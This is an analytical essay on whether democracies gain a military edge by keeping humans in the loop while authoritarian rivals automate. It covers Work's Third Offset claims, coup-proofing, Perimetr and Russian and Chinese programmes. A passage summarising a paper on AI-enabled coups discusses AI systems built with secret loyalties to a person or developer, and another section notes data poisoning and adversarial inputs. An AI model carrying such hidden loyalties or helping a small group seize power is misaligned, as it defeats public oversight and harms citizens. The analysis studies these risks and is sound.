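# Do democracies gain a military advantage by keeping humans in the loop when authoritarian rivals automate?

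## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, predicted that democracies would gain a military advantage over authoritarian states by automating war differently. He argued that authoritarian rulers would hand fighting decisions to machines because they distrust their own soldiers, while democracies, which trust theirs, would keep people in charge of killing and give them machines as helpers. Work made this case while promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme to preserve the American military lead over Russia and China with the help of artificial intelligence. The idea has persisted even though the programme's name has faded. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) restates a strategy whose main recommendations again include leadership in human-machine teaming (people and AI systems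 dividing the work of one task).

### What Work said

The fullest version of the claim comes from a speech on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) offered "a hypothesis" that "authoritarian regimes who believe people are weaknesses in the machine" would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he cited Soviet plans for a fully automatic network for finding and striking targets, and recent remarks by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, about a wholly robotic unit that could fight independently. He said the American advantage lay in "tech-savvy people who've grown up in a democracy, in the iWorld". In coarser language, he said they would thrash people who had grown up with the same gadgets under an authoritarian regime.

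A year later the prediction was milder. Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), the transcript of a public discussion with Work, records the prediction that authoritarian regimes "may gravitate towards more delegation to machines". The earlier version said "will" and predicted total automation, so the 2016 version is harder to refute. Work also said that such regimes see a soldier as "potential sand in the gears", while Americans see a potential spark of innovation.

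According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, a press report of a March 2016 event, Work also thought that autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they concentrate the power to act in a handful of leaders. This second motive differs from distrust, since a ruler who is sure of his officers' loyalty can still want to make every decision himself.

The other half of the claim is a promise about American conduct. Work told the same audience, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," according to *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016), a report by the Pentagon's news service. He made an exception for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare. A month later in Brussels, he said that humans would "always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period",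 but then excepted missile defence, because nobody could sort out 60 incoming missiles by hand (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). So the promise covers offensive strikes. Work also did not treat it as permanent, remarking in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) that his successors would have to look at the question again in 30 years.

It was a promise by officials, whose successors might not keep it. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that Pentagon policy contained a waiver provision that nobody had yet used. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon is now unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Its evidence is the department's decision of 27 February 2026 to reject the limits that Anthropic, an AI company, had set on the use of its products in fully autonomous weapons. That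 evidence is weakened by the account of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on such weapons. Discussing the dispute with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said the Pentagon was neither running autonomous weapons on large language models nor talking about doing so.

### Why a technology programme needed a claim about people

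An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's larger forces with some other advantage. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower asked how many divisions NATO would need to deter the Soviet army by conventional means. His planners answered 92, which he thought far too expensive, and the United States turned to battlefield nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the American strategic nuclear arsenal, so the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer credible. The Pentagon then invested in precision-guided weapons and in the networks of sensors and command posts that direct them. By the mid-2010s Russia and China had such networks too, and Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel launched a third offset strategy in November 2014.

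Work described five building blocks for it:

- learning machines, for defensive tasks too fast for people;
- software that helps a person decide, like the helmet display of the F-35 fighter;
- wearable electronics and similar aids for the individual soldier;
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together, as the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone already did;
- semi-autonomous weapons hardened against jamming and cyberattack.

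From the start, therefore, the American plan included weapons with a good deal of autonomy. Work's contrast with authoritarian states was about who would command those weapons.

Work acknowledged that the plan relied on commercial technology that anybody could buy, and he expected "fast followers". A lasting lead therefore had to rest on something rivals could not copy, which Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, identified as the American people in uniform. The argument about democracy thus also answered the objection that rivals could copy the programme's technology. That doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than one Soviet plan and one quotation from a Russian general. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted that AI and autonomy would give the United States a lasting advantage.

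### In, on and out of the loop

The debate turns on three arrangements between a person and a weapon.

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. For example, the crew of a remotely flown drone such as the American Reaper watches the video feed, picks the target and releases the missile.

A human is *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, can work this way. If more missiles arrive than the crew can handle, an operator switches on automatic mode and the gun finds and shoots at them on its own. The US Navy's larger Aegis air-defence system has had an automatic option since 1986.

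*Full automation*, with the human out of the loop, means that the system selects and attacks targets without a person approving or supervising each attack. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. This small aircraft circles over an area, detects radar signals, and destroys itself by diving into the transmitter. Its crew chooses the area and the time, but not the particular radar.

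An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The term covers the Phalanx in automatic mode as well as the Harpy. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s.

Real weapons are hard to sort into these categories. The Phalanx changes category when its operator switches modes. A radar-hunting missile launched from a fighter flies some distance, turns on its seeker and destroys the radar it finds, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Nobody supervises it after launch, but Horowitz still calls it semi-autonomous because the pilot believed that a legitimate target was there. In the air it behaves much like a Harpy, and the two weapons differ largely in what the person who launched them knew.

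Work uses the terms even more loosely. At Brookings he described an American air commander who, during the fighting off Saipan in 1944, ordered his pilots to look for a Japanese carrier first, failing that a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down to the auxiliaries. Work said an autonomous weapon could follow the same list and a human would still be in control, because a human had designated the targets and set the priorities. By the definitions above, that weapon is fully automated if nobody supervises the attack, because it picks the individual ship. The same weapon can therefore fit both the American pledge and the automation the pledge warns against.

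Other complications arise at the end of the flight and before the shot. Some Ukrainian drones have a pilot until jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, and software then completes the attack (terminal guidance). Before launch, a decision-support system, software that proposes targets for a person to approve, may have shaped what that person sees. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, insist that such systems are not weapons. They also think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it is autonomous. Diplomats in Geneva have spent a decade on the matter and only recently agreed on a characterisation of these weapons, which is still short of a definition.

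Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that human supervision from on the loop decays into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because the machine is faster than its supervisor and people tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias). Deveraux (2026) proposes that US policy define the human judgment it requires across the whole engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Counting "autonomous weapons" is therefore of little use for comparing regimes. A navy full of automatic missile defences may still have a person decide on every offensive strike, and Work's claim is about offensive strikes.

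### Headcount, rank and approval

People arguing about automation and regime type tend to conflate how many soldiers a force needs, what rank makes the decisions, and whether a person approves each strike. A state can change any one of these without changing the others.

Work was concerned with troop numbers from the beginning. In Brussels he said that it was neither economical nor right for democracies to keep the huge standing forces they would need to match an opponent man for man. He wanted machines to make up the difference. He looked forward to a single mission commander directing a whole swarm of uncrewed craft, each of which had previously needed several operators. Such a force would no longer need most of its people, but the commander could still approve every attack, so the machines would not have to take over the decision to kill.

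How much each rank decides is a separate matter. The key concept here is *mission command*, in which a superior gives subordinates the aim and lets them choose the means. It dates from the Prussian and German armies of the nineteenth century, and Work credited the Germans of the interwar years with training people in it to get the most from tanks, aircraft and radio. Its opposite is detailed control from the top. *Democracy's Tactical Advantage*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported on a conference in October 2016 at which General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US officer, described a country he would not name whose central leadership sends orders by datalink to individual parts of the force. He said those forces don't know what to do if the network is cut, whereas Western units, which use their datalinks mainly to share what they see, carry on.

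Selva's unnamed country has centralised command without automating anything, since people still give the orders and carry them out. This matters for Work's prediction because a ruler who distrusts junior officers can move their decisions up to a general instead of automating them. An army committed to mission command, meanwhile, might let a lieutenant launch a weapon that picks its own targets. American speeches often mention trust in junior people together with human approval of each strike, but neither implies the other.

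### The claim in four links

Work's argument becomes testable once it is broken into steps:

1. Rulers who distrust their soldiers replace human decisions with automated ones.
2. Authoritarian states therefore automate more of their fighting than democracies do.
3. Forces that keep a human in the loop fight better than comparable forces that do not.
4. Democracies can keep that edge.

Either of the first two steps could be true without the other. Authoritarian states might automate more for reasons other than distrust, such as a large electronics industry or indifference to civilian casualties. A distrustful ruler might also want to automate but have too few engineers to do it. Even if Work was wrong about what authoritarian rulers want, human approval might still give a military an advantage over any rival that does automate.

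Work's evidence is weakest on whether human approval wins battles. He pointed to the initiative of people who keep operating when the network has gone, and of chess players who beat stronger opponents with a computer's help. Initiative is a reason to have capable people in a force and to let them decide things, but it isn't obviously a reason to require their approval for every shot. Work and Selva expected both sides' networks to be broken, a situation that favors mission command but in which requiring approval from a remote operator may even hurt. Once jamming has cut the link, a drone that needs its operator's consent is useless, while one that can finish the attack alone still works.

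Work gave different answers about whether the edge would last. In April 2015, according to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, he said that authoritarian forces would "never, ever be able to match" the creativity and initiative of American volunteers. In December, when a reporter asked whether the United States had anything that China or Russia could not duplicate, he claimed only "a marked advantage as we start" and conceded that a rival which learned to empower its junior leaders better would be a problem. His fallback argument, in the Department of Defense's November 2015 transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, was that an authoritarian power that copied American methods would have to change its military and ultimately its society, and would then be less likely to fight. On this reasoning, the United States gains whether or not the rival succeeds in copying it. Work gave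 no example of an army that had liberalised its country in this way.

Work also warned at Brookings that democracies would face many more political, moral and legal "strictures" than their authoritarian competitors. He treated these as something to watch rather than as part of their advantage.

### Two rival claims

One can accept nearly all of Work's premises and still reach the opposite prediction, that trusted institutions let democracies automate further than their rivals. He defined autonomy as delegating authority to an unmanned system. In CNAS (2020), a conversation recorded after he had left office, he added that such delegation depends on trust between the operator and the machine. But if delegation requires trust, institutions that are good at trusting ought to delegate more. An army that lets lieutenants decide has had to learn to state aims clearly, set limits and investigate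 when something goes wrong, and these skills are also useful for handing tasks to machines. A ruler who fears losing control has reason to be wary of any agent, human or software, that acts without asking him.

The examples that American officials often cite fit it fairly well. The Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis systems are American, and Iron Dome, whose software determines which incoming rockets to ignore, is Israeli. This is weak support, because American officials are likely to cite American and allied weapons anyway, and all four systems are defensive.

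Sceptics think regime type has little to do with whether a military automates. Missiles arriving at two or three times the speed of sound leave a crew no time to deliberate, whoever governs the country. Horowitz called last-kilometre autonomy "an absolute necessity" for militaries that fight under heavy jamming, without distinguishing between democracies and autocracies. A country that runs short of soldiers will look for machines to replace them. Work's own exceptions for cyber, electronic and missile defence rest on the same logic, so he already agreed with the sceptics in part. The remaining dispute is whether militaries will automate offensive strikes too.

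The three views differ most clearly in what they predict about two states, one democratic and one authoritarian, that face the same threat with similar technology. Work's claim implies that the authoritarian state will delegate more to machines than the democratic one, the reversed claim implies that it will delegate less, and the sceptics expect little difference. Comparing an authoritarian state at war with a democracy at peace cannot show which view is right.

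### Which states count as democracies

Political scientists classify regimes by their institutions, and the main datasets mostly agree on the clear cases. The V-Dem project asks several thousand country experts to rate features such as the fairness of elections and the independence of courts, and sorts states into four classes. A *closed autocracy* does not let voters choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections. An *electoral autocracy* holds such elections, but they are not free or fair enough to give the government a real chance of losing. An *electoral democracy* meets that standard, and a *liberal democracy* also has courts and a parliament that constrain the executive and protect individual rights. The older Polity dataset scores states from −10 to +10, and researchers commonly call a state democratic if it scores +6 or higher. "Authoritarian" here means either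 kind of autocracy, so it covers both China, which is closed, and Russia, which is electoral.

War makes it harder to classify states as democratic or authoritarian, including Ukraine and Israel, which are both central to any discussion of automated warfare. Ukraine has held no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because martial law forbids it, and it sits near the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. V-Dem moved Israel from liberal to electoral democracy in its 2024 report, while Freedom House, an American organisation with its own index, still rated the country as free.

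A regime score also doesn't measure how far a ruler trusts his army, which Work's argument depends on. Some autocrats fear a coup more than a foreign enemy and weaken their own forces to prevent one, a practice known as coup-proofing. Others have little to fear from their generals and leave them largely alone. If distrust drives automation, autocrats who fear their generals should automate more than those who don't, and autocracies should automate more than democracies.

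## Would a ruler who distrusts his soldiers rather rely on machines?

A ruler who fears his own army has a good reason to want machines that can fight in its place, but he will rely on them only if he trusts them, and the people who build and command them, more than he trusts his soldiers. Work assumes in his prediction that such a ruler has that trust, and most of the disagreement is about whether he does.

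Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the ruler, gives a task to an agent who has his own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. When the agent is armed, the ruler also faces what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect him from his enemies is also strong enough to remove him.

Soldiers may refuse a ruler's orders, desert, or change sides, and their officers may stage a coup. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused when coup leaders in Moscow wanted it to storm the Russian parliament. Rulers have long tried to protect themselves by coup-proofing. They promote loyal officers over able ones, move commanders around before they can build a following, keep units from training together, and set up a separate guard to watch the regular army. These measures weaken the army and leave the ruler dependent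 on the guard.

Machines seem to offer a ruler who distrusts his soldiers a way to depend on them less. A machine has no relatives in a crowd of protesters, and plotters cannot win it over by promising a promotion. If machines fight well, the ruler can have a strong force without a strong officer corps. Automation would then be another form of coup-proofing, attractive because he would not have to weaken his army to be safe from it.

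### The case for machines

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Horowitz asked which regimes would want autonomous weapons and warned that a debate confined to the robots of wealthy democracies might miss important trends elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argued that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so they are bound to like the idea of handing some military decisions to algorithms.

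Horowitz made this point in one sentence and didn't test it. He also saw other motives for automating. Democracies would want military AI because it puts fewer soldiers at risk and lightens the burden of war on the population. Rich countries with few recruits, such as Australia, Canada and Israel, would want it because they can find money more easily than people. On his account nearly every kind of regime has a reason to automate, but the reasons lead to different purchases. A government that wants to spare its soldiers can get much of what it needs from remotely piloted drones, with a person still approving each strike, while one that doubts its soldiers' obedience also wants to remove their judgement from the decision.

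A ruler's motive to rely on machines is probably stronger when the enemy is his own population, since soldiers who would readily fire on an invader may balk at firing on their neighbours. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, argued in a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to buy such weapons for use at home. She drew on work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others on how leaders stay in office. Every leader depends on a *winning coalition*, the supporters whose backing is enough to keep him in power, and he keeps their support with money, jobs and privileges. A dictator must also keep the people who carry out the repression happy. Because human beings are, in Roff's words, "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", he has to keep paying them and can never be sure of their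 loyalty.

Autonomous weapons would not need pay or status. Roff imagined them linked to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity. A leader who owned enough of them could frighten his coalition's members into obeying him instead of buying their support.

She anticipated the objection that rulers need bureaucracies, which consist of people who want something in return. She replied that every system of repression so far had relied on human beings, so history is a poor guide to one that doesn't. She also addressed the objection that constant surveillance and terror rarely work for long. She conceded that people might rise up, and thought the outcome would depend on the regime's resources, foreign aid and technical skill. These replies establish only that automated repression is possible. Her argument also depends on a very capable machine that can find opponents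 in a city, judge which are dangerous and act by itself, and no government had such a machine when she wrote.

A decade later, von Knebel reached a similar view in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) after reviewing the literature on why democracies arose and lasted. He expects military AI to make repression easier, and he thinks it could make coups less likely, which would entrench autocrats. This too is a forecast, and von Knebel says that the history of democracy offers small samples and many confounding factors.

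### Soldiers' refusal also protects democracies

An elected leader who wants to stay in power illegally also needs people to carry out his orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson and co-authors, 2025) argues that soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate keep power spread through society, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that AI capable of doing their jobs removes this protection. A head of government could then seize power without persuading an army, and so could a few people at a company that builds military AI. The paper warns in particular about AI systems that are loyal to a single person, and about secret loyalties that a developer builds into a system and that others can't easily detect.

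Other writers have the same worry. The forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that a state's capacity to make weapons may come to depend little on its popularity. Von Knebel adds that rulers who needed mass armies found it easier to raise them if they gave political rights to the men they called up, and that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. If drones replace conscripts, rulers no longer have this reason to share power.

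The theory's prediction is more complicated for democracies, because soldiers who might betray a leader also give citizens some protection against that leader. A democracy therefore has a reason to keep human soldiers apart from how well they fight. But that reason matters to the public, and presidents and defence ministries buy the weapons. Unless a legislature or a court can make them take it into account, an elected leader with authoritarian ambitions will find machines as attractive as a dictator does.

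Soldiers who disobey are not always defending the constitution, and officers have overthrown many elected governments. Human soldiers protect best against a leader's abuse of power in countries where they are loyal to the law and would refuse only unlawful orders. A leader who obeys the law also has the least to fear from soldiers in those countries.

### Who controls the machines?

Even if an automated weapon has no interests of its own, a ruler who relies on it still depends on the engineers who write and update its software, the firm or foreign government that sold it, the technicians who service it and whoever holds the access codes. Any of them might turn it against him, and a ruler who trusts nobody has no reason to trust them. Roff expected regimes that could not develop autonomous weapons to buy them, openly or on the black market. Such buyers would find it very hard to check what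 the seller had left in the code.

Replacing soldiers with machines could even make a coup easier. An ordinary plot needs many people to join in or at least stand aside, and any of them may refuse or inform on the others. If a few people command the machines, a plot needs only those few. The small group in *AI-enabled coups* could just as well be a dictator's intelligence chief and two programmers. Von Knebel expects automation to make coups less likely, but this is therefore true only for a ruler who securely controls the machines himself.

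A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A ruler who has dismissed his soldiers is in much the same position. If the software goes wrong, or a rival takes it over, he has nobody to send against it.

He would also have technical reasons for caution. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) described attacks in which false data cause a neural network to misidentify its inputs with high confidence, a weakness for which the researchers knew of no solution. An attacker can also tamper with a system's training data so that it learns the wrong thing. Older automation follows fixed rules written by people and performs poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. A suspicious ruler might still prefer it because he can have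 a second team of engineers read the rules.

Replacing soldiers with machines can itself endanger a ruler. Military officers often resist technology that threatens their standing. Horowitz's 2018 article gives the example of the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate and which has been relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. American pilots can delay and lobby, but in a country with a history of coups, officers who see that the ruler is about to replace them have a reason to overthrow him first.

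But distrust of software may wear off. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, cites psychological research on this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It found that people are slow to trust information from an algorithm but rely on it more as it becomes more reliable, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. A ruler who has used a system for ten years without trouble might trust it more than he should.

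A ruler who doesn't come to trust machines will probably treat them as he already treats officers he doubts, and keep the decisions at the top. He will want weapons that can't fire without a signal from someone close to him and be wary of weapons that choose their own targets.

### Fewer soldiers, with a human still in the loop

A ruler who distrusts his soldiers may still buy a lot of automation, because machines can help him centralise control. When an order passes through ten officers, each of them can delay, question or refuse it. If software carries the order from the palace to the weapon, the officers lose that chance, while the ruler or someone he trusts still approves the attack.

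Nuclear forces are the obvious place for such a ruler to rely on machines, since the weapons are few and he wants nobody else to be able to fire them. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents can maintain control", and that this might especially attract a regime that fears a coup. Johnson makes the same argument and names China, North Korea and Pakistan as states to which it could apply, though he also says the evidence does not suggest that Beijing has delegated launch authority down the chain of command. Both works describe automating everything between the leader's decision and the launch, which is not full automation because a person still makes the decision.

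Coup fears are also hard to separate from a nuclear state's desire to be sure that it could retaliate after an enemy's first strike. Horowitz and colleagues thought that the states most willing to run the risks of automation would be those that doubted this ability, whoever governed them. Johnson's list of likely automators includes states with centralised command, vulnerable arsenals, or rulers who depend on official dogma. One country can fit all three descriptions, and then it is hard to tell from its choices which motive was at work. Johnson's historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet program designed to warn the leadership of a surprise American nuclear attack. Its input data were often biased, and its results heightened the Kremlin's fears. The program is a good example of how a closed regime can mislead itself with a computer, but it was built out of fear of the United States and is not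 evidence about distrust of Soviet officers.

The same logic could apply to the police. A reader commenting on Roff's post described a nearer-term version of her scenario, in which riot-control robots need a lot of remote human supervision. The operators could be fewer than the police they replace, and could work unarmed in a few buildings, with each one's actions recorded digitally and a few armed loyalists watching them. Robots might also let a government put down protests without creating powerful symbols for the opposition, because it would have no officers to protect and could use more non-lethal force.

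In this arrangement a person could still approve every shot, and the regime would need to secure the loyalty of far fewer people. Work would seem right about authoritarian states judging by the number of robots they used, but wrong judging by who approved the attacks.

Central approval works best when shots are few or communications are good, as with a nuclear arsenal or a riot in the capital. On a long front with hundreds of targets and heavy jamming, a ruler who insists on it may lose engagements that a more trusting enemy would win. He then has to let either junior soldiers or software make the decision, so he must decide which he distrusts less.

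### An invented example

A small calculation brings these arguments together. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a leader judges an armed agent by this rule:

value = fighting value − (risk of betrayal or failure × loss if it happens)

The fighting value of a loyal human force is set at 1.0, and the loss is measured in the same units.

| Leader and agent | Fighting value | Risk | Loss | Value |
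|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure ruler, soldiers | 1.0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Secure democracy, soldiers | 1.0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Either leader, machines that may fail | 0.8 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Insecure ruler, machines that others may turn on him | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.30 |

An insecure ruler has a lot to lose if his soldiers betray him, because he may lose his life as well as his office in a coup. A democracy's soldiers are less likely to betray it, and its leaders can expect to survive a refusal or a mutiny. In this example, machines fight somewhat worse than soldiers and sometimes fail. Their value is 0.70 to either government, while the value of soldiers is 0.50 to the insecure ruler and 0.98 to the democracy. As Work predicts, the ruler automates, even though machines fight worse, and the democracy keeps its soldiers.

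The last row changes only the ruler's beliefs about the machines. If he thinks others are as likely to turn the machines against him as his soldiers are to stage a coup, and that he would lose as much, the machines' value to him drops to 0.30 and he keeps the soldiers. With a loss of 10, the machines lose their advantage when the risk reaches 3 percent, since 0.8 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.5. The prediction therefore depends on whether he thinks the risk is above or below this low threshold.

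The ruler may also be able to have a small crew of hand-picked loyalists operate remote weapons. Suppose the crew has a fighting value of 0.8, the risk of betrayal is 0.02, and the loss from betrayal is 10. The crew is then worth 0.6 to him (0.8 − 0.02 × 10), which is more than an army he fears or machines he suspects, but less than machines he trusts.

The democracy would automate too if machines became good enough. In this example their fighting value would have to exceed 1.08, which is the soldiers' value of 0.98 plus the expected loss of 0.1 from machine failure. Above that point both leaders automate, and the difference between the regimes disappears. Missile defence is arguably such a case already, and the sceptics in effect expect more and more of warfare to become one.

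Evidence could help estimate some of these quantities. Exercises and battles show how well a machine fights compared with a human crew, and tests and accident records show how often it fails by itself. Historians can count coups and mutinies and find out what happened to the leaders, which gives a rough idea of how likely soldiers are to turn on a ruler and how much he loses if they do. But a ruler decides based on what he believes about his own generals, which may differ from the average across many countries. The chance that somebody turns the machines against their owner, which determines whether the ruler in the example automates, is the hardest to estimate because no ruler has yet depended on a largely automated army for his survival.

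The rule also leaves out price and assumes that the leader's interests are the country's, which the argument about soldiers' refusal gives good reason to doubt. If a democracy's citizens could count the value of that refusal in the soldiers' favor, the machines would have to be even better before the democracy bought them.

### What the theory predicts

If distrust drives automation, it should affect which forces a ruler automates first. He has most to fear from troops who can reach the palace, so guards in the capital, internal security forces and nuclear units should get machines before troops on a distant border. A ruler mainly worried about a foreign enemy would start with the forces that face it.

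If a ruler's distrust of his soldiers drives automation, it should also speed up after a failed coup or a purge of the officer corps, even if the foreign threat has stayed the same. Reducing the number of soldiers would not be enough to confirm Work's version, because a ruler who only wants central control would do that too. Work's version also requires that nobody approve individual attacks.

A ruler who distrusts software as much as soldiers would probably prefer code written in his own country. He would give the access codes to his security service rather than the army, and perhaps buy from rival suppliers so that no single firm could disarm him. He would readily buy remotely controlled weapons but be reluctant to buy ones that choose their own targets.

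The clearest difference should appear when a weapon loses contact with its headquarters. A ruler who distrusts only his soldiers would let it carry on and attack, while one who wants to make every decision himself would have it stop or turn back, even if that hurt his forces in battle. The comparison works only between states that face similar jamming.

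## Do authoritarian militaries in fact hand more decisions to machines?

The public record does not show that authoritarian militaries hand more decisions to machines than democratic ones do, with a partial exception for nuclear weapons. Democracies were often early to field weapons that pick their own targets, and have sold several of them to autocracies.

Official promises and technical specifications are poor guides to how a military uses its weapons. A government can promise human control in terms so loose that almost any weapon would meet them. An army can buy a gun with an automatic mode and forbid its soldiers to use that mode.

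### The Soviet network behind Work's prediction

Work's historical example was the reconnaissance-strike complex, an idea that Soviet planners developed in the late 1970s and 1980s under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff. They wanted to link radar aircraft and other sensors so closely to a command post and long-range missiles that a missile could hit a tank column far behind the front within minutes of a sensor detecting it. Computers would collate the sensor reports, match a weapon to each target, calculate its flight and pass on the order, work that staff officers did by hand.

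Soviet engineers distinguished an *avtomaticheskaya* system, which runs without people, from an *avtomatizirovannaya* one, which automates the calculations but leaves people some of the decisions, which can include the decision to fire. Their command systems normally carried the second label, but English readers can easily miss the difference because "automated" is a natural translation of both words. Planners may have hoped to go further eventually, but the label is a reason not to read every Soviet plan for automated command as a plan to remove the commander.

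The Soviet Union never completed such a complex for a land war, partly because its computers and electronics were too far behind, but it did build some of the pieces. Manevr, an automated command system that reached a limited number of units in the 1980s, passed reports and orders between headquarters. At sea, the Legenda satellites looked for enemy ships and sent their positions to submarines carrying Granit missiles. According to Russian accounts, the missiles in a salvo could share data in flight and divide the targets among themselves. If so, the Granit had a good deal of autonomy after launch, but nobody has fired it in a war, and the submarine's captain would have decided when to shoot.

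Soviet air defence was a clearer case of distrust, or at least of tight control. Ground controllers steered fighter pilots towards their targets and could send some commands directly to the aircraft's autopilot. This moved decisions from the pilot to the controller.

Work himself later described the complex as the Soviet version of something all the major powers were building. In a 2018 interview with Defense & Aerospace Report, *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, he said that Americans call it a battle network, the Chinese an operation system and the Soviets a reconnaissance-strike complex. He also recalled that the United States had shown Moscow its own version in the early 1980s, in a demonstration called Assault Breaker. Because the Americans were building such a network at the same time and finished first, the Soviet complex is weak evidence that authoritarian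 militaries are especially inclined to automate.

### Perimetr and nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to full automation in its plans for nuclear retaliation. Perimetr, a system that entered service in 1985, would have let the country strike back after an American attack had killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on the testimony of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket-forces officer who had worked on the system.

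By this account, the leadership would switch on Perimetr in a crisis, giving a small duty crew in a deep bunker conditional permission to act. If the crew then lost contact with the leadership and sensors indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast the signals to launch the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviets also considered and rejected a version without the crew.

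Perimetr therefore kept humans in the loop, although they would have had little information and would have been strongly expected to fire. It bypassed the officers at the missile silos, whom a suspicious leadership might have wanted to leave out. But it gave the last decision to a few fairly junior men in a bunker, which would be an odd choice for rulers who trusted none of their soldiers.

President Eisenhower, facing the same problem in the late 1950s, gave senior American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The United States later had command rockets too, but it relied more on senior officers, while the Soviet Union relied more on special hardware. This contrast is probably the best historical support for Work's prediction. The Soviet motive is still hard to establish, since Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to fear a surprise attack.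 Yarynich thought Perimetr made the world safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait before responding to a radar warning of incoming missiles.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. Outsiders don't know whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to standing orders for officers.

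Johnson wrote in a Modern War Institute article, published before that law, that nuclear-armed states generally agreed not to hand such decisions to machines. He expected democracies to be more reluctant to use AI in nuclear command because of their accountability, mature civil-military relations, and shared values with allies. This forecast is plausible, but he doesn't compare actual command systems to support it.

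### Russian robots before 2022

Russia inherited Perimetr, but its ground robots were far from the independent unit Gerasimov had talked about. In 2018 Russia tested the Uran-9 in Syria. Soldiers used radio to drive this small uncrewed armoured vehicle and fire its cannon and missiles. Russian engineers reported that the operators had repeatedly lost contact with the vehicle and that among buildings they could control it only within a few hundred metres.

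Russia did better at centralising command. In 2014 it opened a national control centre in Moscow that gathers information from across the armed forces. So a regime that fits Work's description rather well had moved information and authority upwards, while its combat robots still needed a nearby operator to control them by radio. It may have preferred central control, or its engineers may not yet have been able to build more independent robots.

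Russia may have since handed more decisions to machines. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and hit a target without an operator. But Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, thinks autonomous drone technology has yet to fulfill its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

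### What Chinese officers write

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect war to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI will do much of the analysis, planning and control for which officers now use computer networks. The American specialist Elsa Kania surveyed their writings in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The title comes from a prediction by Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, that fighting will at some point become too fast for human minds to follow. Armies would then have to leave many decisions to machines.

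Chen's argument is about speed, and an American missile-defence officer could accept it without distrusting anybody, even though it sounds like the authoritarian enthusiasm that Work expected. Work gave a similarly strategic account of Chinese motives in the 2018 interview with Defense & Aerospace Report. He said the Chinese believed that AI, robotic vehicles and swarms would let them "bound over the United States".

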